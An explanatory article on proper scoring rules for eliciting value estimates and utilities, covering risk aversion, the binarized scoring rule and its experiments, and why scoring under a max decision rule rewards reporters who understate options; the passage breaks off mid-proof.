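# Proper scoring rules for stated value estimates, and when self-reported expected utilities can be trusted

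## What is a stated value estimate, and how can it be scored?

A stated value estimate is a number that a person or a program gives for how good the result of a choice will be on average. For example, an engineer might tell a factory that a new machine will save 40,000 euros a year, or a game-playing program might assign an expected number of points to each available move. Whoever asks for the estimate usually cannot inspect the beliefs behind it and can only compare it with the result. A scoring rule is a formula, announced before anyone answers, that turns the estimate and the result into a payment or a grade. An honest answer earns the most under some formulas, but not under others, including several in everyday use.

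The theory began with weather forecasts. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published the best-known rule for scoring probabilities in 1950, and in 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage worked out which rules reward people for reporting their true expected value. Economists now use such rules to pay people for stating their beliefs in experiments, and machine-learning researchers use the same formulas, called loss functions, to train programs that predict. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) treats all of these as one problem, in which one party holds information that another wants and the payment must make truthful reporting the first party's best choice.

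People mostly ask for value estimates when they have a choice to make, so the estimate can determine what they do, whereas a rain forecast has no effect on the rain. The mathematics is simplest when the estimate influences nothing, and the harder cases all build on that case.

### A safe option and a risky one

The principal asks for estimates, chooses between options, and gives the reporter a score. The reporter states the estimates and can be a person, a program, or a hypothesis inside a learning program, since a hypothesis also implies numbers that one can check. After taking an option, the principal observes a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. An option's expected reward, or mean, is the sum of its possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability. A value estimate is a claim about that sum.

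Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 2, while a risky one gives 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise gives nothing. The risky option's expected reward is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, although no single try gives 4. The variance of its reward, which is the expected squared distance from the mean, is 0.4 × 6² + 0.6 × 4² = 24, while the safe option has a variance of zero.

A principal who wants the most reward over many such choices should take the risky option, and needs only the two means to see that. Frongillo and Kash make the same point with the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who doesn't need the whole probability distribution of tomorrow's rainfall if its expected value is enough to decide.

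Now suppose that the principal has already chosen the risky option, so its reward will be observed whatever the reporter says. The reporter knows the odds, cannot change them through its report, and receives only the score. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of methods for eliciting beliefs, also assumes that the outcome is independent of the report. Suppose also that the reporter is risk-neutral and wants to maximize its expected score, since a risk-averse reporter may distort its answers.

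### Three ways to pay for the same number

The most common payment for an estimate of a mean is a fixed sum minus a penalty proportional to the squared error. Write m for the report and y for the reward that follows. The expected squared error of a report on the risky option is

24 + (m − 4)².

This is because the error y − m is the sum of y − 4, which is luck, and 4 − m, which is the report's deviation from the mean. Squaring the sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, which averages to zero because the probability-weighted average of y − 4 is zero. A report of 4 therefore has an expected squared error of 24, and a report of 6 has one of 24 + (4 − 6)² = 28. Luck contributes 24 whatever the report is, and any expected error above that comes from reporting a number other than 4.

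Absolute error, which many people would find the more natural measure, is minimized on average by reporting the median, the value that splits the probability in half. For any report m between 0 and 10, the expected absolute error is 0.4(10 − m) + 0.6m = 4 + 0.2m. That is 4 at a report of 0 and 4.8 at a report of 4, so the reporter does best by reporting 0 for the risky option. The median is 0 because the reward is 0 with probability 0.6. A principal who took that 0 for an expected reward would choose the safe option and give up 2 on average.

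*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) reports a simulation in which the winning forecaster depended on how error was measured. Three forecasters predicted a volatile asset value with a long-run average of 1, over 100,000 days. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and always stated the true mean for the day, an "optimist" always said 5, and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist had the lowest average absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. When Gneiting divided each absolute error by the forecast, the optimist won.

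All of these measures are used in practice. In the most recent of the business surveys that Gneiting collected, 9% of respondents used squared error, 36% used absolute error and 44% used absolute error as a percentage of the outcome. Gneiting proposes telling forecasters in advance either the formula or the quantity wanted, and making sure the two match. A statistician who knew that absolute error would decide the ranking could state the median instead of the mean. In the simulation, this lowered the statistician's score to 0.86, clearly better than the pessimist's.

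A third scheme pays the reporter m, the stated value, whatever happens next, so the best report is the largest number the principal will accept. Few principals would write such a contract on purpose, but a prize for the most promising proposal, with no later check on results, has the same effect. Adding a penalty for error limits the exaggeration but does not remove it. If the reporter receives m minus a quarter of the squared error, the expected payment is m − 6 − (m − 4)²/4. This peaks at m = 6, which is 2 more than the reporter's actual expectation of 4.

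### Which rules make honesty best

Let S(m, y) be the payment for report m when the reward turns out to be y, with higher payments better. Let μ be the mean of the reporter's own beliefs about the reward. The rule S is proper if reporting μ gives at least as high an expected payment as any other report, whatever the beliefs are, and strictly proper if every other report gives less. Statisticians often reverse the sign, so that lower scores are better, and they tend to call rules for single-number reports "consistent" rather than "proper".

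Minus the squared error is strictly proper for the mean, and it belongs to a large family. Take any convex function G, meaning one whose graph curves upward or runs straight but never bends downward, and pay

S(m, y) = G(m) + G′(m)(y − m),

plus, if the principal likes, any term that depends on y alone. Here G′ is the slope of G. The extra term cannot affect the reporter's incentives, because no report changes it.

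The proof that honesty is optimal takes a few lines. Only the mean of y matters to the expected payment, since y enters the formula multiplied by a number that the report fixes. A reporter who believes the mean is μ and states m therefore expects

G(m) + G′(m)(μ − m).

This is the height, at μ, of the straight line that touches the graph of G at m. A convex curve never dips below such a line, so the expected payment is at most G(μ), and reporting m = μ achieves exactly that. If G is strictly convex, the line meets the curve only at m, so any report other than μ lowers the expected payment. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, draw this picture for reports of probabilities, and it works the same way for means.

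What the reporter loses by misreporting is the gap between the curve and the line:

D(μ, m) = G(μ) − G(m) − G′(m)(μ − m).

This quantity is a Bregman divergence. When G(m) = m², it equals (μ − m)², and the score is m² + 2m(y − m), which is y² minus the squared error. For the risky option and a report of 6, the gap is 4, the difference between expected squared errors of 28 and 24.

Under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for a mean belongs to this family. Gneiting credits the theorem to Savage and also gives a general method, due to Kent Osband, from which it follows. Suppose a reward can take only two values, a below m and b above it, with probabilities that make m the mean. If reporting m is optimal, the slope of the expected payment with respect to the report must be zero at m. The slopes of S(m, a) and S(m, b), weighted by their probabilities, must therefore cancel. This holds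 for every such pair only if the slope of S(m, y) is w(m)(y − m), with the same weight w(m) for every reward y. The weight cannot be negative, because reporting m would then have a lower expected payment than nearby reports. Integrating the slope with respect to the report gives the formula above, with w as the second derivative of G. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) still uses this "Bregman class" as the complete list of strictly proper scores for a mean. Savage also proved that squared error is, up to a constant factor, the only member of the family that depends on the size of the error alone.

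Frongillo and Kash explain why convexity appears so often. For each possible report, the reporter's expected payment is a straight-line function of their belief. An honest reporter gets the highest of these payments at every belief, so their expected payment follows the upper edge of a set of straight lines, which is always convex.

The same linearity means that no scoring rule based on a single observed reward can elicit a variance. If the reward is certain to be 0, its variance is 0, so a rule that elicited variance would have to make 0 the best report. The same holds if the reward is certain to be 10. If a fair coin decides between the two rewards, the expected score of any report is the average of its scores in the two certain cases, so 0 is still the best report, even though the variance is now 25. Means avoid this problem because mixing two beliefs with the same mean leaves that mean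 unchanged, and a well-chosen rule can elicit the mean from one reward.

Under a proper scoring rule, a reporter expects its best score from stating what it believes, but that belief can be wrong. A reporter who believes the risky option has a 0.6 chance of paying 10, when the true chance is 0.4, will state 6. It expects an average squared error of 24 but gets 28, so the mistake shows up in its score over many trials. On a single trial, the worse estimate can score better. This happens 40% of the time, when the risky option pays and the report of 6 has a squared error of 16 while the report of 4 has one of 36. After 100 independent trials, the reporter who said 4 is ahead with a probability of about 97%.

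### A score as an average over decisions

There are infinitely many convex functions, and so infinitely many proper rules. Honest reporters who know the truth have no reason to care which one the principal picks. The choice matters when reporters are mistaken, because different rules penalize different mistakes. The clearest way to explain the difference is to ask what the estimate might be used for.

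*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) starts with Alice deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with it and nothing without it. She should therefore carry it when her probability of rain is above 2/5. An error in her probability matters only if it puts her on the wrong side of 2/5, in which case she loses 3 more than she had to in the rain, or 2 more in dry weather. A rule that penalizes her by exactly these amounts is proper, because her true belief always leads to the decision she expects to be best. It is not strictly proper, because it gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 the same score.

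The safe option corresponds to the 2/5 in the running example. A principal who follows an estimate of the risky option takes that option if the estimate exceeds 2. Chen and Waggoner prove that every decision problem corresponds to a proper score, which gives the reporter the realized payoff of the principal's best decision given the report. Here the score is y for any report above 2, and 2 for any other. Reports of 4, 7 and 10 all have an expected score of 4. A principal who will face only this one alternative has no practical reason to distinguish between them.

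A principal usually cannot be sure what the alternative will be. Next month the safe option may pay 5, or 1. Averaging the losses over all the thresholds that might arise, weighted by how likely each is and how much is at stake, gives a score that penalizes every error at some threshold. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that this construction covers every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, proved the counterpart for the mean of any real-valued quantity, which is the case that matters for rewards. In their example, an investor can pay a cost θ now for an uncertain revenue y later, and invests when the forecast exceeds θ. Every proper score for a mean is a weighted average of such an investor's regrets, where regret is the shortfall from what someone who knew y in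 advance would have earned. Philosophers have reached the same construction by asking how to measure an estimate's closeness to the truth. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) extends Schervish's formula from probabilities to estimates of other quantities and connects it to Bregman divergences.

The weights are the w(m) from the previous argument, the second derivative of G. Squared error gives every threshold the same weight, 2. Schlag and colleagues illustrate this with a small market for probabilities, which also works for the risky option. As the price rises from zero, the reporter can buy two units of a claim on the reward for every unit the price climbs, and its report is the price at which it stops buying. A reporter who expects 4 should stop at 4, because above that price each unit costs more than it pays on average. A reporter who continues to 6 buys four more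 units and overpays by 1 on average for each. The total loss is 4, which matches the gap found earlier between the reports. Selling larger amounts at some prices than at others would give another proper rule, with more weight at those thresholds.

The rule that pays y ln m − m for a positive report m provides a contrast with squared error. It comes from G(m) = m ln m − m and gives threshold t a weight of 1/t, so decisions count for more when the safe alternative pays less. The table gives the expected loss, relative to an honest report of 4, for two mistaken reports on the risky option. Its last two columns show the average loss to a principal who acts on each report when the safe alternative pays 2 and 5, respectively.

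| Report | Squared error | y ln m − m | Alternative pays 2 | Alternative pays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.25 | 1.42 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 0.76 | 0 | 1 |

Both rules are strictly proper, but they rank the two mistakes differently. Squared error gives the better score to the report of 1.5, which would lead the principal to reject the better option when the alternative is worth 2. The second rule gives the better score to the report of 7, which does harm only when the alternative is worth between 4 and 7. Choosing between the rules means stating which alternatives the principal expects to face, and a principal who has no idea can weight them equally.

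Levinstein interprets the familiar scores for probabilities as different ways of weighting thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. The spherical score gives more weight to the middle. A homeowner considering fire insurance needs to distinguish a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.0001, and something close to the logarithmic score suits that purpose near zero. The fit is imperfect even there, since nobody's insurance decision depends on the difference between one in a million and one in ten million.

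Some comparisons do not depend on the weights. If two reports lie on the same side of the mean, every strictly proper rule prefers the nearer one, because the farther report leads to all the same wrong decisions and some others. Real forecasters' errors fall on both sides, so Ehm and colleagues suggest plotting each forecaster's average loss at each threshold, in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is nowhere above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper rule. Often the curves cross, and the better forecaster then depends on the user's decision threshold, which a single average score would not show. In one comparison, *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) advises users with a threshold below about 8 to follow forecaster A and those with a higher one to follow forecaster B.

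### How an estimate stops being a bystander

All of these results assume that the estimate is separate from the thing it describes. Levinstein lists three assumptions that the decision-based argument needs: acting does not influence whether the event occurs, believing does not influence it either, and the belief has no value to its holder apart from the decisions it leads to. The first assumption excludes many estimates. Levinstein contrasts the probability that you will be promoted with the probability that you will be promoted if you bribe your boss, and sets the second kind aside. A value estimate is of the second kind, because it is an estimate of the reward that will follow if the principal takes a certain option, and the principal may not take it.

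An estimate can therefore affect whether anyone ever tests it. Suppose the principal will take the risky option only if its estimated value exceeds the safe option's value of 2. If the reporter says 1.5, the principal takes the safe option and nobody learns what the risky one would have yielded, so there is no y to put into the formula. A reporter who states values for both options also influences which one gets scored. If the principal always takes the option with the highest estimate, ordinary proper scoring no longer guarantees honesty.

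The reporter may also want something besides a good score. A consultant has a reason to give a high estimate for the risky project if their firm will earn a fee for running it, just as a job applicant has a reason to sound confident. The fee has the same effect as the bonus for large claims in the earlier calculation, which moved the best report from 4 to 6 even though the penalty for error still applied.

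Announcing an estimate can also change the reward. Suppose the risky option is a new product, and publishing an estimate of 4 attracts extra customers. If this raises the product's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected reward rises from 4 to 6. The estimate was correct for the odds before publication, but publishing it made it too low.

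## Can a reporter's own utilities be elicited, and do risk attitudes distort the answer?

A scoring rule needs a result to compare with the report. A town planning a new park can ask a resident how many people will visit it in the first year, and later count the visitors. It can also ask how much the resident will value the park, but no count could show that answer to be wrong. Comparing the answer with one the resident gives a year later would not help, because the resident could get a perfect score by repeating the number.

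The first question is about a reward that the principal will observe. The second is about a utility, a number for how good an outcome is by the reporter's own standards. Even if everyone answered the second question honestly, the principal would not know how to compare different people's numbers.

### Why utilities have no common unit

In standard decision theory, a utility function summarizes someone's choices, including choices between gambles, by assuming that they take the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose Ben assigns a utility of 0 to an evening at home, 3 to a concert and 5 to a film. He is then indifferent between the concert and a gamble with a 60% chance of the film and a 40% chance of staying at home, because 0.6 × 5 = 3. Utilities of 0, 30 and 50 would describe the same choices. In general, multiplying all utilities by a positive number a and adding a constant b,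 which is called a positive affine transformation, turns every expected utility E into aE + b and leaves their order unchanged. Ben's choices therefore can't show which of these scales is right.

Now suppose that Anna, who will spend the evening with Ben, gives 0 to staying at home, 10 to the concert and 4 to the film. If we add her numbers to Ben's, the concert totals 13 and the film 9 on his first scale, but the concert totals 40 and the film 54 on his second. The ranking reverses, although neither of them has changed their mind. Ben's 50 for the film also doesn't mean that he likes it more than Anna likes the concert.

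One way to create a common unit is to score each person's worst outcome 0 and their best outcome 1. The concert then wins by 1.6 to 1.4. But this gives someone who hardly cares how they spend the evening as much weight as someone who cares a great deal. Another way is to ask how much money each person would pay, which gives more influence to rich people because they can spare a euro more easily. Choosing either method means judging how much each person should count, and the principal has to make that judgment because it can't be derived from a payment formula.

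A principal can learn a lot about one person's preferences by letting that person's report determine what they receive. To learn how someone ranks a set of items, the economist Healy recommends in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* asking for the whole ranking, drawing two of the items at random, and giving the person whichever they ranked higher. A false ranking can't get them a better item from any pair, but it can get them the one they like less.

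### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism

Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a similar method for money values in 1964. The reporter states the most they would pay for an item, and the principal then draws a price at random. If the price is below the stated amount, the reporter buys the item at that price. Otherwise there is no sale.

Suppose the item is worth 6 to the reporter and every price between 0 and 10 is equally likely. A bid of 8 gives the same result as a bid of 6 unless the price falls between 6 and 8. The price falls in that range 20% of the time, and the reporter then pays 1 too much on average, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. A bid of 4 also loses 0.2, because 20% of the time the reporter misses a purchase that would have brought an average gain of 1. A bid of b loses (b − 6)²/20 on average, which is a scaled-down squared-error penalty.

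The bid affects which prices the reporter accepts, but not the price they pay. An honest bid therefore does at least as well as any other at every possible price, whatever the reporter's attitude to risk. Healy, in *Explaining the BDM*, presents such mechanisms as a list of simple choices, one of which the experimenter later carries out. Each row might offer a choice between the item and a sum of money that rises from row to row. The only assumption needed is that people never choose a gamble that is worse than another in every case.

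If the item is itself uncertain, the mechanism elicits its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the reporter likes exactly as much. Suppose the reporter would receive, in money, the proceeds of the earlier risky option, which yields 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. For a risk-neutral reporter, the certainty equivalent is 4, the expected value. A risk-averse reporter whose utility is the square root of the money has an expected utility of 0.4 × √10 ≈ 1.26, the same as for a sure 1.6. This reporter would honestly answer 1.6, which is low enough to make the principal wrongly take the safe option. Schlag and colleagues give the formula for turning a certainty equivalent into a probability when the reporter is risk-neutral. Applied to the risk-averse reporter's answer, it would give 0.16 instead of 0.4.

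### How risk aversion changes the best report

Scoring rules have the same problem when they pay in money. Suppose an event has a value y of 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and the reporter receives 1 − (y − r)² euros for a stated probability r. A reporter who believes the probability is 0.8 and says so gets 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. With square-root utility, the reporter chooses r to maximize

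0.8√(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.2√(1 − r²).

The best report is about 0.74. Compared with an honest report, it pays about 3 cents less if the event happens and 9 cents more if it does not. The reporter gives up less than half a cent on average for a smaller difference between the two payments.

Risk aversion makes this reporter's answer less extreme, not necessarily lower. If the same reporter estimates the reward of the risky option and is paid 1 − ((y − m)/10)² for a report of m, the best report is about 4.25, slightly above the true mean of 4. A report of 5 would remove all risk, because both possible rewards are 5 away from it and so give the same payment. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, by contrast, the same reporter would understate the option's value.

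*Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences* (Chambers, Healy and Lambert, 2019) shows that under every continuous, strictly proper rule, risk-averse reporters compromise between stating their belief and reducing the spread of their payments. The more risk-averse they are, the more weight they give to reducing the spread. A reporter who cares only about the worst case ignores their belief and picks the report that pays the same whatever happens.

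### Correcting the report or changing the payment

Savage's simplest remedy was to keep the payments small, because most people are close to risk-neutral about small sums. If that is not enough, the principal can correct the distorted reports afterwards. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, had students in Amsterdam state probabilities under a squared-error rule. The students then chose among 21 gambles that had the same pairs of payoffs but known odds. If a student facing known odds of 80% picked the gamble that corresponded to a report of 70%, the researchers read that student's earlier reports of 70% as beliefs of 80%.

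The corrections were small. The researchers excluded three of the 21 students, whose choices gave no consistent correction. For the others, 79% of the reports were within five percentage points of the corrected belief, and the correction lowered the average only from 60.8% to 60.3%. But a student could earn at most about 56 US cents for one estimate, so the experiment is weak evidence about reports with high stakes. Offerman and other co-authors published a fuller version of the method in 2009.

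If the principal knows the reporter's utility function, it can adjust the payment to correct for it. For example, it can pay a reporter with square-root utility the square of the usual score. The reporter's utility is then the original score, so the reporter does best by being honest. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, study exponential utility, −exp(−θz), where z is the payment and a larger θ means more risk aversion. They show that a rule s is proper for such a reporter exactly when the transformed payments exp(−θs) are the tangent lines of a positive concave function. In the risk-neutral case, the payments themselves are the tangent lines of a convex function.

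They also ask which of these rules gives the reporter the strongest incentive to do research that takes effort before reporting, when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. With two possible outcomes, an optimal rule only has to distinguish reports above the prior probability from reports below it.

These rules work only if the principal knows θ. Liu and Saona looked for rules that work for every value of θ. Apart from rules that ignore the report, they found essentially only those that pay a higher amount if the outcome the reporter called more likely occurs, and a lower amount otherwise. The principal can learn from such a rule whether a probability is above one half, but not whether it is 0.6 or 0.9. For some common families of utility functions, Chambers and colleagues offer a two-step procedure in which the reporter truthfully states both their risk aversion and their belief. Healy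 doubts that such measurements carry over between situations, writing in the *Toolbox* that a preference measured in one context often reveals "almost nothing about behavior in another".

People also depart from risk neutrality in ways other than curved utility. In many experiments, they choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, proves that a rule adjusted only for utility then elicits the distorted probability. Under a standard formula for the distortion, with the parameter value Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains, someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 would report about 0.61. Carvalho suggests measuring the distortion with events of known probability and then reversing it. The method used in Amsterdam corrects for both effects at once, because it compares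 reports with choices without having to identify why they differ.

### Paying in chances of a prize

Savage also suggested rewarding reporters with chances of winning a fixed prize. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) turned the idea into a general procedure. The principal computes the report's error, draws an independent random number, and awards the prize if the error is smaller than the number. If the number is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is (y − r)², the chance of winning is 1 − (y − r)².

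Paying reporters with a chance to win a fixed prize removes the effect of curved utility because only two payments are possible. If the chance of winning is P, expected utility is P·u(prize) + (1 − P)·u(nothing), which rises linearly with P. All reporters who prefer the prize to nothing therefore want the highest P, however risk-averse they are. The method also works for value estimates. If the error for the risky option is ((y − m)/10)², a report of 4 wins with probability 0.76 and a report of 6 with probability 0.72.

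The argument assumes that reporters combine their own belief with the known odds of the random draw into a single probability, and care only about that probability. In the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy (2026) calls the general experimental evidence for this assumption "pretty negative" but notes that scoring-rule experiments have been an exception. Hossain and Okui found their rule more accurate than paying the quadratic score in money, and Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout found that paying in chances made people act as if their utility were linear.

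A choice list can elicit a probability without this assumption. Each row offers a choice between a prize if the event happens and the same prize with a stated probability, and the reporter marks where they would switch. Using the list to elicit a mean also assumes that the reporter treats an uncertain percentage chance of winning as equivalent to its average. Healy therefore advises experimenters to elicit the mode or the median instead of the mean. That advice would not help a principal choosing between the safe and the risky option, since the risky option's mode and median are both 0. The principal could instead ask for the probability of a reward of 10 and calculate the mean.

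### What people do when they see the incentives

By 2022, many economists had adopted the binarized rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether knowing the payments makes people more truthful. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability (0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8) that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to state that probability, so the researchers knew the truthful answer. The prize was 8 dollars. Each student answered ten such questions, each followed by two harder ones that asked them to update the probability after seeing balls drawn from the urn.

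All the students read that an accurate answer would give them the best chance of winning. Groups of about 60 differed in what else they learned about the payments. The table shows how often each group stated a probability different from the one they had just been given.

| What students learned about the payments | False reports, all questions | False reports when the probability was not 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
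| The chance of winning for every possible answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of the procedure | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% |

False reports tended to move toward one half when people had full information, but not when they had no details. Another group started with no details but learned after each round what chance of winning they had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

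In the Pittsburgh data, students' measured risk attitudes did not predict who misreported, although economists had usually blamed this pull toward the center on risk aversion and expected the binarized rule to remove it. The payments suggest another explanation. When the true probability is 0.8, moving the report from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. The overall chance of winning falls by one percentage point. A student who dislikes the prospect of a 36% chance, or who does not combine the two cases correctly, will find the change attractive. One student wrote that "leaving each chance at 75 percent was my best chance" of making money. A report of 0.5 guarantees a 75% chance whichever urn it is.

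The researchers then removed the belief questions and let 162 people choose directly from the list of paired chances, knowing that the first chance in each pair had a 20% or 30% probability of counting. Most failed to choose the pair with the highest overall chance. When the probability was 20%, about half chose a pair whose two chances were closer to equal. Since nobody was reporting a belief, this is strong evidence that the payments themselves cause at least part of the bias.

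The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men had been more confident than women of winning a tournament. Men's stated probability of coming first was 15 percentage points higher than that of women with the same performance when participants did not see the payment details, but the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant when they did.

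### Replications and simpler questions

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the bias toward the center. In new experiments, however, Healy and Kagel found little deliberate misreporting. They had pairs of students agree on an answer by chat, so that any plan to manipulate the report would appear in writing. On an easy question about drawing a red marble, 97% of individual answers under the binarized rule were correct, compared with 92% when students had no details of the payments. Ten pairs discussed what the payment calculator showed, often because they did not know the answer, but hardly any deliberately departed from what they believed. On harder questions, the students without payment details did worst.

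Healy then ran a version of the Pittsburgh test online with about 500 American adults and did not reproduce its result. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The Pittsburgh students moved a slider while the chances of winning changed on the screen, whereas Healy's participants typed a number. Healy also scaled down the payments of the binarized rule. The most likely explanation is that the bias depends on how prominently the screen displays the payments. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered another repetition of the experiment to look for further explanations, and it ran in October 2025.

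Healy and Kagel also tried a rule that rewards lying. It pays in proportion to the probability a participant gave to the outcome that occurred, so the best answer is always 0% or 100%. Most participants told the truth anyway. This weakens the case that proper rules keep people honest in such experiments. Many participants seem to answer the question without working out how to profit from it. In Sonnemans and Offerman's second experiment, students on a flat fee worked as hard and estimated as well as those paid by a proper rule. Burdea and Woon, in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, likewise found no difference in average accuracy between a flat fee and two incentive schemes, and the flat fee took the least time. Unlike a consultant or a job applicant, however, none of these participants stood to gain from the researchers believing a false answer.

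Several researchers now favor simpler procedures. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, argues for replacing both corrections and binarized payments with menus of choices. Hao and Houser (2012), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, tested a "clock" version of one such mechanism, in which the offered chance of a prize rises until the participant stops it. They found it more accurate than asking for the number directly. Danz and colleagues suggest asking only whether a belief is above the threshold that matters.

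The safe and risky options have the same expected reward when the risky option has a 20% chance of paying 10, so that is the threshold for choosing between them. The principal could let the reporter choose between a prize if the risky option pays and a 20% chance of the same prize. A reporter who believes the risky option has a 40% chance of paying would lower their chance of winning the prize by 20 percentage points if they chose wrongly. Under the binarized rule, stating 0.2 instead of 0.4 would lower it by only 4 points. But the principal can settle a bet on the risky option only by trying it.

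## Why does ordinary scoring fail when the highest estimate decides the choice?

Suppose the principal follows the max rule, taking the option with the highest stated value. The reporter knows this and states a value for every option. The principal then observes the reward of the option it took and applies an ordinary proper scoring rule only to that option's estimate. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a similar arrangement in 1999 for markets in which traders bet on the results of possible decisions and bets on the rejected options are cancelled. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, call this approach a natural proposal but show that it does not reward accuracy.

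### How a false estimate earns a better score

In the running example, the safe option always gives 2, and the risky one gives 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. If the reporter honestly states the expected values, 2 and 4, the principal takes the risky option, and the reporter's expected score under squared error is −24. If the reporter instead states 1 for the risky option, the principal takes the safe one and receives 2 less on average. The safe option gives exactly the stated 2, so the principal sees a perfect forecast and the reporter scores 0, the best possible score.

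| Stated for safe | Stated for risky | Option taken | Expected score | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | risky | −24 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | risky | −28 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | safe | −9 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | safe | 0 | 2 |

Overstating the safe option also beats honest reporting, but the scoring rule penalizes the error when the reward is 2 instead of 5. Understating the risky option brings no penalty, because nobody will compare the stated estimate of 1 with a result.

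Under squared error, an honest estimate of the option taken has an expected score of minus that option's variance. The reporter can get the principal to take any option by stating lower values for the others. Its best plan is therefore to estimate the option with the smallest variance accurately and understate the rest, regardless of the mean rewards. It would score just as well by steering the principal to a third option that always gave nothing, since that is as predictable as the safe one. Doubling the payments would double the gain from lying, from 24 to 48. Adding a fixed fee would not change the gain, because the reporter would receive the fee whichever option the principal took.

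*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a traffic forecaster who finds jams on Route A hard to predict and traffic on Route B easy to predict. By forecasting a terrible jam on Route A, the forecaster can send all the drivers to Route B, predict the traffic there correctly, and avoid any penalty for the false forecast.

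Minus the squared error, −(y − m)², equals 2my − m² − y². The last term does not contain the report m, so it does not affect the reporter's incentives when the report cannot affect y. But here the report determines which option's reward the principal observes. The average of y² is 40 for the risky option and 4 for the safe one, so the last term lowers the reporter's expected score by 36 more when the principal takes the risky option. Without that term, an honest report would have an expected score of 16 if it led to the risky option and 4 if it led to the safe one. Scoring rules that leave out this term can fix the problem for the option the principal takes.

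### Othman and Sandholm's impossibility theorem

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analyzed this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their example, the principal wants a project to succeed and can choose between two options, which succeed with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, works through it with the logarithmic score, signed so that higher is better. After an honest report, the principal takes the first option, and the reporter's expected score is

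0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

If the reporter states 0.2 for the first option and an honest 0.25 for the second, the principal takes the second. The expected score is then

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56.

The lie halves the chance of success but improves the reporter's score. Boeken and colleagues get the same result with the Brier score, which rises from −0.25 to about −0.19.

More possible outcomes can strengthen the temptation to steer the choice toward a worse option. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer compare a best option that has several equally likely outcomes with a worse option that is certain to lead to one bad outcome. With ten outcomes, an honest forecast of the best option has an expected score of 0.1 under their version of the Brier score, compared with 1 for the bad option.

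Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper for the max rule. A scoring rule is symmetric if swapping the outcome labels in both the forecast and the result leaves the score unchanged. For example, a reporter who gives success a probability of 0.8 and sees a success must get the same score as one who gives failure a probability of 0.8 and sees a failure. The Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores are all symmetric. Hudson explains that symmetric rules are appealing because a principal can use them without deciding how good each outcome is, which is hard when there are many outcomes.

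Quasi-strict properness is a weaker form of strict properness. An honest report must always be among the reporter's best reports, and every best report must be accurate about the option it leads the principal to take, but the reporter may lose nothing by lying about the other options. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, corrected the original definition to allow for ties. If two options each have a 0.5 chance of success and the reporter states 0.4 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the principal takes the second, whose estimate is correct, so the corrected definition allows this as a best report.

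This proof sketch has three steps. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest estimate when the principal takes an option with success probability p.

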